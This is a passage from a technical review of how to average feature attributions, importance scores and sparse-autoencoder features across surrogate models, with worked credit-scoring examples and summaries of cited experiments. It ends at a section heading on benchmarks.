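Scores from surrogates that predict the same output in the same units need no rescaling. If one surrogate predicts probabilities and another predicts log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), no single factor converts between their scores. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. The analyst has to compute all the scores on one output scale or combine only their ranks.

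SHAP attributions also depend on the background input. In the credit example, income's attribution in the income-only surrogate is 2 against a background of zeros, but 0 against a background of people with the same income as the applicant, even though the surrogate uses only income. If each surrogate uses its own training sample as background, their attributions may differ because of the samples rather than the models.

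Averaging over backgrounds is harmless for a single model, because the result is the attribution against the pooled background. When comparing or averaging attributions across models, the analyst should use the same background for all of them.

### Learned features have no common numbering

Input features at least have names, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own features. The autoencoder is a surrogate for one layer of a network. That layer turns each input into a vector, a list of numbers, and the autoencoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and its weight on a given input is its coefficient.

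The numbering of these features is arbitrary. Suppose one autoencoder has (1, 0) as feature 1 and (0, 1) as feature 2, and another has them the other way round. They compute the same function, but averaging their features by number makes both features (0.5, 0.5), which can reconstruct only vectors along one diagonal. Averaging the weights of whole networks has the same problem, because the order of their hidden units is also arbitrary.

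The usual remedy is to match the features before averaging. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each feature has a direction and an encoder vector, which controls the inputs it responds to. They counted a feature as shared if matching by direction and matching by encoder vector both gave the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7.

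By this test, two autoencoders with 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M from different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one autoencoder. The overlap decreased with the number of features and increased with training time. Many of the unshared features still had convincing descriptions, so a feature that is easy to interpret may not appear in another run.

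Matching makes it possible to average features across models, but the algorithm pairs every feature with something, so a match alone doesn't make averaging safe. The average of two perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, so it would pass a 0.7 threshold against both even though they have nothing in common. The analyst must therefore check similarity before averaging. The sign of the cosine also matters, because *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) matches features by its absolute value. Two opposite directions then count as a perfect match, but their average is zero.

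Features that point in nearly the same direction may still function differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026; not the Li cited for the credit-score simulation) removed a feature from an image-processing network, separately removed its match from another seed's autoencoder, and compared the two changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

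In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of 2,560 matched pairs passed. In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. Li also kept every direction but swapped the encoder vectors, so that matched features pointed exactly the same way but responded to different inputs. None of 640 pairs passed this check.

A cheaper test compares what the two features add to the layer itself. Its error is

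$$1+r^2-2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' coefficients over many inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. With the limit at 0.25, this rule mispredicted the full test for only 23 to 34 pairs per setting. The smallest possible error for given cosines is $1-(c\rho)^2$, so a pair with $c=0.7$ has an error of at least 0.51 and cannot pass. The common threshold of 0.7 is therefore much too loose for anyone who wants to treat two features as interchangeable.

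### Combining autoencoders without averaging features

Some autoencoders trained from different seeds learn different features that span the same subspace. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, under a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none, but the unstable features together spanned similar subspaces in every run. In two dimensions, for example, one seed may learn the horizontal and vertical directions and another the two diagonals. No feature from one seed has a cosine above 0.71 with a feature from the other, but both pairs span the same plane. A statement about the plane therefore means the same thing across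 seeds, while a statement about "the horizontal feature" does not.

Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built new autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these autoencoders rebuilt the layer's vectors nearly as well as an ordinary one. The method selects features that some run learned, so it never averages two directions, although the extra training shifts some of the selected features.

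Another approach is to average the outputs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that averaging the reconstructions of $J$ autoencoders is the same as putting all their features into one dictionary and dividing every coefficient by $J$. This requires no matching, and each feature keeps its direction. Gadgil et al. compared ensembles of eight autoencoders with a single autoencoder that had as many features as the whole ensemble. On the language model Gemma 2-2B, the ensemble explained 97.4% of the variance and the single autoencoder 94.8%. The ensemble was also more stable across runs, with an average closest cosine of 0.63, compared with 0.27 for the single autoencoder. On two smaller models, the ensemble was again more stable but explained less variance than the single autoencoder (89.5% against 94.6%, and 92.9% against 98.7%).

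A drawback of the ensemble is duplication. If all eight autoencoders learn the same feature, the ensemble holds eight copies, each at an eighth of the strength, and removing one leaves most of the effect in place. Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions by deleting the 20 features most closely linked to gender. On a scale where 1 matches a classifier trained on balanced data, the ensemble scored 0.021 for professors versus nurses and the single large autoencoder scored 0.047. Both scores are low, but the ensemble did worse on all four pairs of professions, and they suggest that leftover copies of the gender features are the reason.

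## Averaging signed attributions

Averaging the outputs of several autoencoders needed no matching, because the average is also a function that can be run. Averaging the outputs of surrogates works the same way and gives the mean model. For SHAP and some other methods, the mean model's attributions equal the average of the members' attributions, so the averaged attribution is always consistent. It is also realisable if two more conditions hold.

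### Conditions for a realisable average

Let the members $g_1,\dots,g_M$ be valid models, so that each belongs to the allowed class $\mathcal{G}$ and has a mismatch of at most $\varepsilon$. The average of their attributions is the exact attribution of a valid model if three conditions hold:

- The attribution method is linear in the model.
- The class $\mathcal{G}$ contains the average of any models in it.
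- The analyst measures mismatch with a convex loss.

Linearity means that adding or scaling models adds or scales their attributions:

$$\phi(h_1+\alpha h_2,\,x)=\phi(h_1,x)+\alpha\,\phi(h_2,x).$$

SHAP has this property because it only subtracts one model output from another and averages the differences. Write $\bar g$ for the mean model. Putting it into the SHAP formula gives

$$\phi_i(\bar g,x)=\mathbb{E}_{z,\pi}\bigl[\bar g(r_{S\cup\{i\}})-\bar g(r_S)\bigr]=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{z,\pi}\bigl[g_k(r_{S\cup\{i\}})-g_k(r_S)\bigr]=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\phi_i(g_k,x),$$

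where $r_S$ is short for $r_S(z,x)$. The middle step replaces $\bar g$ with its definition and uses the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Shaikhina, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations*, proved this result. They also checked it on ensembles of 10 to 100 small neural networks, where the two sides agreed to five decimal places.

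Expected gradients, another attribution method, is also linear. It takes the model's slope with respect to a feature at random points on the straight line from a background input to the case, multiplies it by the feature's change in value, and averages the products. Averaging models also averages their slopes, so the same proof works. With a single background input, the method is called integrated gradients.

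The proof assumes that every member has the same background and output scale. The scale also determines which mean model the average describes. Suppose two surrogates give an applicant log-odds of refusal of 0 and 4, or probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98. Averaged log-odds attributions describe a model that gives the applicant log-odds of 2, or a probability of 0.88, while averaged probability attributions describe a model that gives a probability of 0.74.

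Linearity shows that the average is the attribution of $\bar g$, and the condition on the class puts $\bar g$ in $\mathcal{G}$. It remains to show that $\bar g$ is within the tolerance. Write $\ell(g(x_i),f(x_i))$ for the loss at one input, so that $D(g)$ is the average loss over the inputs. A loss is convex if the loss of an average output is never larger than the average of the losses. The squared difference, the absolute difference and the log loss are all convex. Applying this inequality, known as Jensen's inequality, at each input and then averaging over the inputs gives

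$$D(\bar g)\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}D(g_k)\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

For the squared difference, there is an exact formula for the improvement:

$$D(\bar g)=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}D(g_k)-\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g_k(x_i)-\bar g(x_i)\bigr)^2 .$$

The last term is the spread of the members' outputs around their mean, so the mean model gains most when the members' outputs differ most. In the credit example, the income-only and deposits-only surrogates each have a mismatch of 0.01. The spread is also 0.01, so the mean model's mismatch is zero. The mean model is $x_1+x_2$, the network's own formula, and its attributions are (1, 1), the average of (2, 0) and (0, 2).

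As in the two-copy example, the average changes with the mix of members. Two income-only formulas and one deposits-only formula would give (1.33, 0.67), which is also realisable because it belongs to a formula with a mismatch of about 0.001. The proof works for any fixed non-negative weights that add up to one, so it covers every weighted average of the members' attributions, including (1.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.9) in the credit example. The theorem therefore guarantees that a plain average describes some valid model, but it gives no reason to prefer that model to the others and doesn't establish whether the average is close to any member.

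Shaikhina and colleagues choose weights so that a finite ensemble approximates the average attribution over a whole model class, with each model weighted by its probability given the data. They suggest equal weights or weights based on validation accuracy. With surrogates, the choice of weights needs its own justification, because all the members already pass the fidelity test.

### Trees and rules that cannot be averaged

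Many classes of readable models don't contain the averages of their members. For example, one single-split decision tree might refuse applicants with low income and another might refuse applicants with low savings, where nearly everyone with either has both. For an applicant with both, explained against a baseline applicant with neither, the trees' attributions to income and savings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). A single-split tree uses only one feature and gives the other an attribution of zero, so no tree in the class has this explanation.

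Allowing a second split solves this case, but the problem returns with more members. A single tree that reproduces the average has to apply the splits of every member in turn. Reproducing the average of ten depth-3 trees that use different features may require a tree of depth 30.

Removing the depth limit is still not enough if the trees must answer yes or no. Suppose that two of three surrogates use income and one uses savings, so the average is (0.67, 0.33). A yes-or-no model that accepts the baseline applicant and refuses the applicant in question can treat the two mixed cases, low income alone and low savings alone, in four ways:

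| Refuses for low income alone | Refuses for low savings alone | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | (1, 0) |
| No | Yes | (0, 1) |
| Yes | Yes | (0.5, 0.5) |
| No | No | (0.5, 0.5) |

None of the four has attributions of (0.67, 0.33). The mean model does, but it outputs two thirds when only income is low, which a yes-or-no model cannot do.

The average of two linear formulas over the same list of features is another linear formula over that list. If each formula is limited to three terms, however, their average can have six. Similarly, averaging the outputs of two neural networks with 50 hidden units each gives a network with 100, which is too large if the size is fixed at 50.

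The condition on the class is sufficient but not necessary. In the example of the three credit records, some yes-or-no rule over all three records has attributions of one third each, although the class of such rules doesn't contain the averages of its members. An analyst who can't rely on the condition has to search the class for a model with the averaged attributions.

Another option is to include mean models in the class from the start. The explained model may then be hard to read, because the average of twenty short trees, for example, is a forest of twenty trees.

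### A majority vote outside the tolerance

A combined classifier's labels can differ from the network's on more inputs than any single member's do, because the share of inputs with differing labels is not a convex loss.

Suppose there are 30 inputs and a tolerance of 7%. Three surrogates each give the wrong label, meaning a label different from the network's, on two of the same three inputs:

| Input | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Surrogate C | Majority vote |
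|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 to 30 | right | right | right | right |
| Mismatch | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10% |

All three surrogates pass, but their majority vote fails. The trees' failure had to do with the model class, but this one does not, because the vote is a yes-or-no classifier like its members.

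Keeping the average of the three outputs as a number between 0 and 1, instead of taking a vote, lowers the mismatch. On each of the three difficult inputs, the average is two thirds of the way to the wrong label, which gives a squared error of 4/9. The mean squared error over the 30 inputs is 4.4%. Each member's mismatch is 6.7% on this measure, so the mean model is well inside the tolerance. Rounding its outputs to yes or no raises the error on each difficult input from 4/9 to 1.

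The vote can be wrong on an input only if more than half of the members are wrong there, so its mismatch is always less than twice the members' average. An analyst who needs the vote to stay within 7% can require each member to stay within 3.5%. The vote often does better than its members. If the three surrogates made their errors independently, it would be wrong on about 1.3% of inputs. But surrogates of one network may well fail on the same difficult inputs, and then the vote improves much less on its members.

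The averaged attributions describe the mean model and may not describe the vote. In the example with two income rules and one savings rule, the majority vote always follows income, so its attributions are (1, 0), while the averaged attributions are (0.67, 0.33). An analyst who deploys or tests the vote but reports the averaged attributions is explaining a different model. Testing the mean model takes little extra computation, because the members' outputs are already available from their fidelity tests.

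### Methods that are not linear

Mean absolute SHAP violates the linearity condition because it takes absolute values, and model reliance violates it because it divides one loss by another. The section on averaging importance scores covers the consequences.

LIME is linear only under some conditions. It changes the input slightly many times, runs the model on the altered inputs and fits a small linear formula to the outputs. If every member gets the same altered inputs and LIME keeps all the features, the fitted coefficients are linear in the model's outputs, so the average of the members' explanations is the explanation of the mean model. Usually LIME keeps only the few features that fit best, and these can differ from model to model, which breaks linearity. Laberge and colleagues leave LIME out of their analysis because it does not meet their two requirements, linearity and a fixed total.

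### What the average keeps and what it loses

Averaged SHAP attributions still add up to the mean model's prediction gap, which is its output for the case minus its average output over the background. Suppose one surrogate has attributions (1.0, 0.8) and a gap of 1.8, and another has (1.2, 1.2) and a gap of 2.4. The averaged attributions are (1.1, 1.0), which add up to 2.1, the mean model's gap. The network's gap may be different, such as 2.0 or 2.3, so the total is right for the network only to the extent that the mean model matches it on this applicant and on the background.

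A feature that no member uses gets an average of zero. If every member gives a feature a positive attribution, the average is positive too. When the members agree on which feature has the larger effect, the average preserves that ranking if they also agree on the signs, but may not otherwise. For example, members with attributions (3, 1) and (−3, 1) agree that the first feature has the larger effect, but their average is (0, 1).

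Cancellation can also hide a feature that every surrogate uses. In the earlier example with two identical income columns, suppose the network outputs $x_1$. Two faithful surrogates are $2x_1-x_2$ and $x_2$. For an applicant with both values equal to 1 and a background of zeros, their attributions are (2, −1) and (0, 1), and the average is (1, 0). Both surrogates use $x_2$, but its averaged attribution is zero. A loan officer who sees that zero would conclude that the second column doesn't matter, which is true of the mean model, $x_1$, but not of either surrogate.

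In this case the zero is also correct for the network. But a network that computed $0.5x_1+0.5x_2$ would give the same outputs on all the data, so the same two surrogates would be faithful to it and their average would still be (1, 0). The zero would then be wrong for the network too. As in the credit example, a single query at $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ would distinguish the two networks.

Opposite signs also shrink an average even when they don't cancel completely. If an analyst ranks features by the size of their averaged attribution, the features whose direction the models disagree about most tend to rank low, alongside features that hardly affect any of the models.

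Shaikhina and colleagues report the variance of each attribution across the ensemble's models along with its average. The variance separates features whose attributions cancel out from features whose attributions are all zero. Attributions of −1 and 1 have the same average as two zeros, but their variance is 1 instead of 0. The researchers varied the models' starting points and training cases. For gradient-boosted trees trained on census data about income, the variance of the exact Shapley values was more than five times as large for people whose predictions varied unusually widely across models as for the rest. The estimated variance changed little once an ensemble had about 60 models.

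They conclude that analysts shouldn't rely on current attribution methods when the model is uncertain, and should at least report the uncertainty in the explanation. Screening cases by the spread of predictions would miss the example with the two income columns, where the surrogates give identical predictions for every applicant but attributions of −1 and 1 for the same feature. The variance of the attributions does reveal this conflict.

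### Experiments that measured agreement

The theorem guarantees only that the average describes some valid model. Experiments are needed to tell whether averaging improves explanations, and the answer depends on what they measure.

In 2023, Ley and colleagues measured how closely different models' explanations agree. They trained 1,000 networks on each financial data set, drew 50 separate groups of up to 20 networks from them, combined each group into one model and compared the explanations of all 1,225 pairs of combined models. Their strictest measure for the leading features was the chance that two models have the same five largest attributions for an applicant, with the same signs.

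With input gradients, a simple method that computes the model's slope for each feature, two single networks almost never met this standard on the home-equity data. Combining 12 networks raised the figure to about 40%. With SHAP, two single networks gave the same sign to all 23 features for 2% of applicants, and two combinations of four networks did so for 9%. Cancellation probably causes many of the remaining reversals, because an average close to zero can easily change sign when the group of networks changes.

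Ley and colleagues also found ways to increase agreement while training fewer networks. One method averages many copies of a trained network, each with random noise added to its weights. Another samples networks along a path of nearly constant loss between two trained ones. With both methods together, two trained networks achieved the same 40% as 12 networks combined in the ordinary way.

The noise experiment also shows that agreement between explanations is weak evidence that they are correct. On the home-equity data, adding noise to the first layer's bias terms and averaging 20 copies raised the average overlap between two models' top five features from about 0.62 to 0.74, with accuracy nearly unchanged. With more noise, agreement could keep rising while test accuracy fell, so two models' explanations can become more similar because both models have become cruder.

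When the attributions are linear and the networks are independent draws from the same training procedure, the typical distance between the averages of two groups is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. Averages over 20 networks are therefore about 4.5 times closer together than the attributions of single networks. As the groups grow, their averages converge to the average for that procedure, but a different procedure can have a different average, regardless of which is closer to the original network.

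### Experiments that measured truth

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* tests averaging on 81 simulated data sets, each with 5,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome. The data sets differ in the number of features (10, 20 or 30), the strength of the correlation between one pair of features, and the number of squared terms and interactions in the formula for the outcome. For each data set, the paper compares the attributions averaged over the ten best models with those of the most accurate single model.

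They scored both kinds of explanation on direction and strength. For direction, they changed one feature of a case by one to three standard deviations and checked whether its attribution moved the same way as the true outcome. For strength, they ranked the features by importance and computed the correlation with the ranking that the same explanation method produced for the true process.

The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the results. The main text reports that averaging over models improved SHAP's score for direction. The appendix reports that averaging significantly lowered this score, and that the only significant improvement was in LIME's score for strength. In both accounts, averaging left serious errors on some data sets. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether averaging SHAP over models helps on average, but it is good evidence that averaging does not reliably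 eliminate serious errors.

Part of this is unsurprising given the design. The correlation between the paired features is 0, 0.5 or 1, so in 27 of the 81 data sets one feature is an exact copy of another. The outcome formula gives the two features separate coefficients, which no model can recover from the data, as in the two-copy example.

Two other comparisons combine explanation methods instead of models. Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés (2025), in *WISCA*, simulated six data sets with 10 to 75 features, of which only three or four determined the target. They trained six types of model on each, from logistic regression to neural networks, and explained every model with methods that included SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and permutation importance. They then combined each model's explanations in six ways and scored each combination by how near the top it ranked these features.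 The score measures how well a combination identifies the features that matter, but ignores the sign and size of their effects.

The arithmetic mean did well, but usually a little worse than WISCA, the method Banegas-Luna and colleagues propose, which ranked all the true features at the top in four of the six data sets. Counting how often a feature appeared near the top of a list worked well on some data sets and poorly on those where one model fitted badly. The geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root, failed throughout. A single zero makes the product zero, so a feature with attributions of 0.6, 0.5 and 0 has a geometric mean of 0 and an arithmetic mean of 0.37. The geometric mean also gives no sensible result when some attributions are negative. The harmonic mean has the same problems and also did badly.

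WISCA rescales each explanation so that its smallest attribution becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. It also gives less weight to uncertain predictions, with a weight of 0 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.64 for a prediction of 0.9. The rescaling removes the signs. Attributions of −2, 0 and 2 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so a feature with no effect scores higher than one with a strong negative effect. Because the rescaling differs between explanations, the combined numbers are not the attributions of a mean model.

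The simulated data also limit the conclusion. Banegas-Luna and colleagues drew every feature from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, apparently without correlations, so a model had no closely related features to choose between. The description of the data must also contain a mistake, because the rule for one class requires a sum below −4, but that sum cannot fall below −1 when every feature is between 0 and 1.

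They also tried WISCA on real cervical cancer data. For two of the six models, the combined explanation gave high importance to the patient's record number. The explanation may well describe those models correctly, but it is no guide to the causes of cancer.

Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026), tested combined explanations of image classifiers on everyday photographs and three sets of medical images. In the main experiment, they explained one classifier with ten attribution methods and combined the results to choose the 20 most influential patches of each image. They then masked those patches and measured how well the classifier performed. Lower scores were better because they meant the patches mattered more.

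Simple averaging did worse than the best single method. It scored 0.37 against 0.34 on photographs and 0.57 against 0.52 on images of skin lesions (lower is better). The average was also less stable on the skin images. When Xu and colleagues added random noise to them, its score worsened by 0.053, compared with 0.011 for the best method.

Four voting rules for ranking the patches had mixed results when they combined all ten methods, scoring 0.35 to 0.39 on photographs and 0.51 to 0.55 on skin images (lower is better). In theory, these rules work best when each explanation is a noisy copy of one true ranking and large errors are much rarer than small ones. Xu and colleagues therefore kept only as many of the top explanations as they needed for the distances from the combined ranking to fit this pattern. The scores improved to between 0.30 and 0.32 on photographs and to 0.48 or 0.49 on skin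 images, better than the best single method. Some of the gain may come from leaving out the weaker methods, and Xu and colleagues didn't apply the same selection to simple averaging.

The masking test measures how much the classifier's performance depends on the chosen patches, although a masked image may be unlike anything the classifier saw in training. It does not test averaging across models, because all ten explanations describe the same model. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues trained several models on disjoint parts of a data set and combined their explanations. The results were about the same as when all the models used the same data, so dependence between the models seems to have little effect on how well the combination performs.

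## Averaging importance scores

Averaging signed attributions across the members gives the exact attributions of the mean model. This is not guaranteed for importance scores, because each one includes a step that is not linear in the model's output, such as taking an absolute value or squaring an error. The average of the members' scores can therefore differ from the mean model's score by a factor of ten.

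### Five ways to score a feature

For feature $j$ and model $h$, mean absolute SHAP is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j(h,x_i)\bigr| .$$

It uses only the model's outputs, so a feature can score highly in a model that predicts badly. The other four scores measure loss. For a surrogate, the loss $\ell$ compares the surrogate's output with the network's output $f(x)$.

Permutation importance is the difference version of model reliance, the rise in loss from shuffling one feature between cases:

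$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(h(\tilde x_j,x_{-j}),f(x))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(h(x),f(x))\bigr].$$

Here $\tilde x_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in another, randomly chosen case, and $x_{-j}$ stands for the original case's other features. Breiman introduced the score for random forests.

Conditional feature importance uses the same formula but draws $\tilde x_j$ only from values that fit the case's other features. For example, an applicant with high deposits gets the income of someone else with high deposits. The score therefore measures what a feature adds beyond the others. The analyst has to estimate which values go together. *xplainfi* (2026) describes an R package with several estimators that have different trade-offs. Scores from different surrogates are comparable only if the analyst uses the same estimator for all of them.

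Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) is the loss of a model trained without the feature minus the loss of the model trained with it. Fisher and colleagues treat LOCO as a property of the training algorithm. They point out that because it compares two models, it does not measure how much either one relies on the feature.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE, which applies the Shapley value to loss. They define the predictive power of a set $S$ of features as

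$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(h_\varnothing,f(x))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(h_S(x),f(x))\bigr],$$

where $h_\varnothing$ is the model's average output and $h_S(x)$ is its average output over cases that share $x$'s values for the features in $S$. A feature's SAGE score is the average rise in $v$ when it joins the set, over all orders of joining. The scores add up to the predictive power of all the features together. Finding cases that share the known values is hard, so in practice Covert and colleagues fill in the unknown features from randomly chosen cases. They note that this changes the scores to reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less.

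Importance scores can disagree even about a single model. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals that explained 90% of the variance on test data. Permutation importance and LOCO both ranked temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data among the top six features, but in different orders. Ewald and colleagues add that no single score can measure both the information a feature provides alone and the information it adds to the other features.

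### Two identical columns

In the two-copy example, let both features equal the same standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1. A faithful linear surrogate $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, whose weights sum to 1, has a loss of zero before shuffling. Shuffling $x_1$ changes its output by $w_1(\tilde x_1-x_1)$. The two values are independent and each has variance 1, so their difference has variance 2, and the expected squared change is

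$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w_1^2(\tilde x_1-x_1)^2\bigr]=2w_1^2 .$$

A general formula for linear models by Fisher and colleagues gives the same result.

The member with weights (2, −1) has importance scores of (8, 2), and the member with weights (−1, 2) has scores of (2, 8). The average of their scores is (5, 5). The mean model has weights (0.5, 0.5) and scores of only (0.5, 0.5).

No faithful linear surrogate has the average scores (5, 5). Each weight would have to be 1.58 or −1.58, so the two would sum to 3.16, 0 or −3.16, but a faithful surrogate's weights must sum to 1. A non-linear model that outputs the larger of the two members' outputs does have these scores. It is also faithful, because the members agree on all the data. Unlike either member, it raises its output whenever the two columns differ, in either direction. Whether a faithful model can have the average scores therefore depends on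 whether the model class allows such non-linear models.

The gap between 5 and 0.5 comes from disagreement between the members. The average of the squared weights equals the square of the average weight plus the variance of the weights, so the average score is $2(0.5)^2+2(2.25)=0.5+4.5$, and nine tenths of it comes from the variance. When members disagree about a feature's direction, averaged signed attributions shrink, but averaged importance scores still reflect how strongly each member relies on the feature.

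The other scores behave differently on the same two members:

| Score | Member (2, −1) | Member (−1, 2) | Average of scores | Mean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | (1.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.2) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| Permutation importance | (8, 2) | (2, 8) | (5, 5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Conditional importance | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| LOCO | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
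| SAGE, cases that share known values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| SAGE, randomly chosen cases | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Conditional importance is zero because each column determines the other, so the replacement value always equals the original. LOCO is zero because a surrogate trained on the remaining column is still exact. Every model in the table depends on income, so these zeros don't mean that income is unimportant.

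When SAGE averages over cases that share the known values, it always gives two perfectly correlated features equal scores. The network would get (0.5, 0.5) even though it ignores $x_2$, as it did with the matching form of SHAP. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects to SAGE for this reason, and adds that most features end up with non-zero scores, which makes the list of important ones unmanageable.

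When cases are chosen at random, each SAGE score in this example equals the feature's weight, so the two procedures agree. This happens because the surrogates are linear and match the network exactly. If the match is not exact, a squared term remains and the procedures can differ.

Fidelity also does little to limit permutation importance. Ewald and colleagues calculate permutation importance for the formula $x_1-x_2$ on two identical columns that are unrelated to the target. The formula outputs 0 for every real case, yet each column has an importance of 2. Adding this term to the network's formula gives the member $2x_1-x_2$. The addition does not reduce fidelity, but it raises the score of $x_1$ from 2 to 8.

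### Random forests already use both procedures

A random forest averages its trees' predictions, so software can score feature importance for each tree or for the whole forest. *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) compares how four popular packages compute permutation importance. Breiman and Cutler's original method shuffles a feature, measures how much each tree's loss rises on the cases left out of its training sample, and averages the increases over the trees. The R package ranger follows this method exactly, while randomForest also divides by a standard deviation. The Python library scikit-learn measures how much the whole forest's loss rises when the feature is shuffled in separate test data. The R package randomForestSRC can score either the trees or the forest.

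If a forest's two trees behaved like the two members above, a package that averages over trees would report 5 for each column, and one that scores the forest would report 0.5. Bénard and colleagues proved that the versions converge to different quantities as the data grow, so they can rank features differently, although analysts use them interchangeably. Bénard and colleagues consider it more natural to score the forest, because the forest makes the predictions. Scoring the forest still leaves a problem, since the limits also contain a term that grows with the dependence between features.

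### Scoring the ensemble or averaging the scores

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* that, for LOCO and SAGE, scoring the ensemble (the mean model) gives more accurate results than averaging the scores of individual models. This goes against earlier work such as the Rashomon Importance Distribution, which summarises scores across models.

Accuracy here means closeness to importance in the population. Paillard and colleagues write $f_\star$ for the best possible predictor of the outcome, which is unobservable, and define the true importance $\psi_\star$ of a feature as its score when computed from $f_\star$. The excess risk $\mathcal{E}$ of a trained model is its expected loss minus the expected loss of $f_\star$. It comes from a model class that may be too simple, a finite training sample, and random choices in training, such as starting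 weights.

For LOCO, the error in a feature's score is

$$\psi_n-\psi_\star=\mathcal{E}^{-j}-\mathcal{E}+O_P(n^{-1/2}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}^{-j}$ is the excess risk of the model trained without feature $j$. The last term is sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of cases $n$. Earlier theory treated the excess risks as negligible. Paillard and colleagues argue that neural networks and random forests learn too slowly for this, especially with many features.

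Suppose the true LOCO score of a feature is 0.50, and the models have an average excess risk of 0.30 without the feature and 0.20 with it. Single models then give the feature a score of about 0.60. Averaging many of these scores removes noise, but the average stays near 0.60. Because the loss is convex, averaging the models' outputs instead lowers both excess risks, which can move the score closer to 0.50.

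The size of the improvement depends on how similar the members are. With squared loss, $B$ members and a correlation $\rho$ between the outputs of any two of them, Paillard and colleagues derive

$$\psi_n^{\text{ens}}-\psi_\star=(\psi_n^{\text{sub}}-\psi_\star)\Bigl(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{B}\Bigr)+O_P(n^{-1/2}).$$

The superscript "ens" marks the ensemble's score and "sub" the average of the members' scores. With ten members and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, so the score in the example falls from 0.60 to 0.555. Using a hundred members at the same correlation lowers the factor only to 0.505, whereas ten members with a correlation of 0.1 lower it to 0.19. Diversity therefore matters more than the number of members. If all the members produce the same outputs, the factor is 1 and averaging them has no benefit.

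The formula gives a larger reduction in error than its proof supports. The proof divides excess risk into variance and squared bias, which is the error that remains after averaging over all possible training runs. Averaging outputs reduces the variance but not the bias, so the factor can apply to the whole error only if the bias is the same with and without the feature. This matters for surrogates because a short decision tree that cannot follow a network's curve has a large bias, which remains even after averaging many retrained trees.

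Paillard and colleagues also limit their claim to models whose excess risk shrinks more slowly than the sampling noise. They say theory does not show which procedure is better for models that learn faster.

### Why some scores gain little

SAGE also compares models given different sets of features, so its error is a weighted sum of the differences between their excess risks. Scoring the ensemble reduces these excess risks, as it does for LOCO.

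Permutation and conditional importance compare a model's loss on the real inputs with its loss on altered ones. The model's excess risk enters both losses and cancels. According to Paillard and colleagues, the remaining error is proportional to the model's error rather than to its square. The error of an averaged output is the average of the members' errors, so averaging the members' scores and scoring the averaged model give the same error in this term.

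This result doesn't apply to the two-copy example, where the permutation scores differed tenfold. For permutation importance, the proof assumes that every combination of feature values is possible, so that a model that is accurate on real cases is also accurate on shuffled ones. Two identical columns violate this assumption, and the members agree on every real case but disagree on the shuffled ones. The finding that the choice hardly matters for permutation importance therefore doesn't extend to strongly correlated features, which are also the ones that tend to give equally faithful surrogates different explanations.

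### Benchmarks and the UK Biobank

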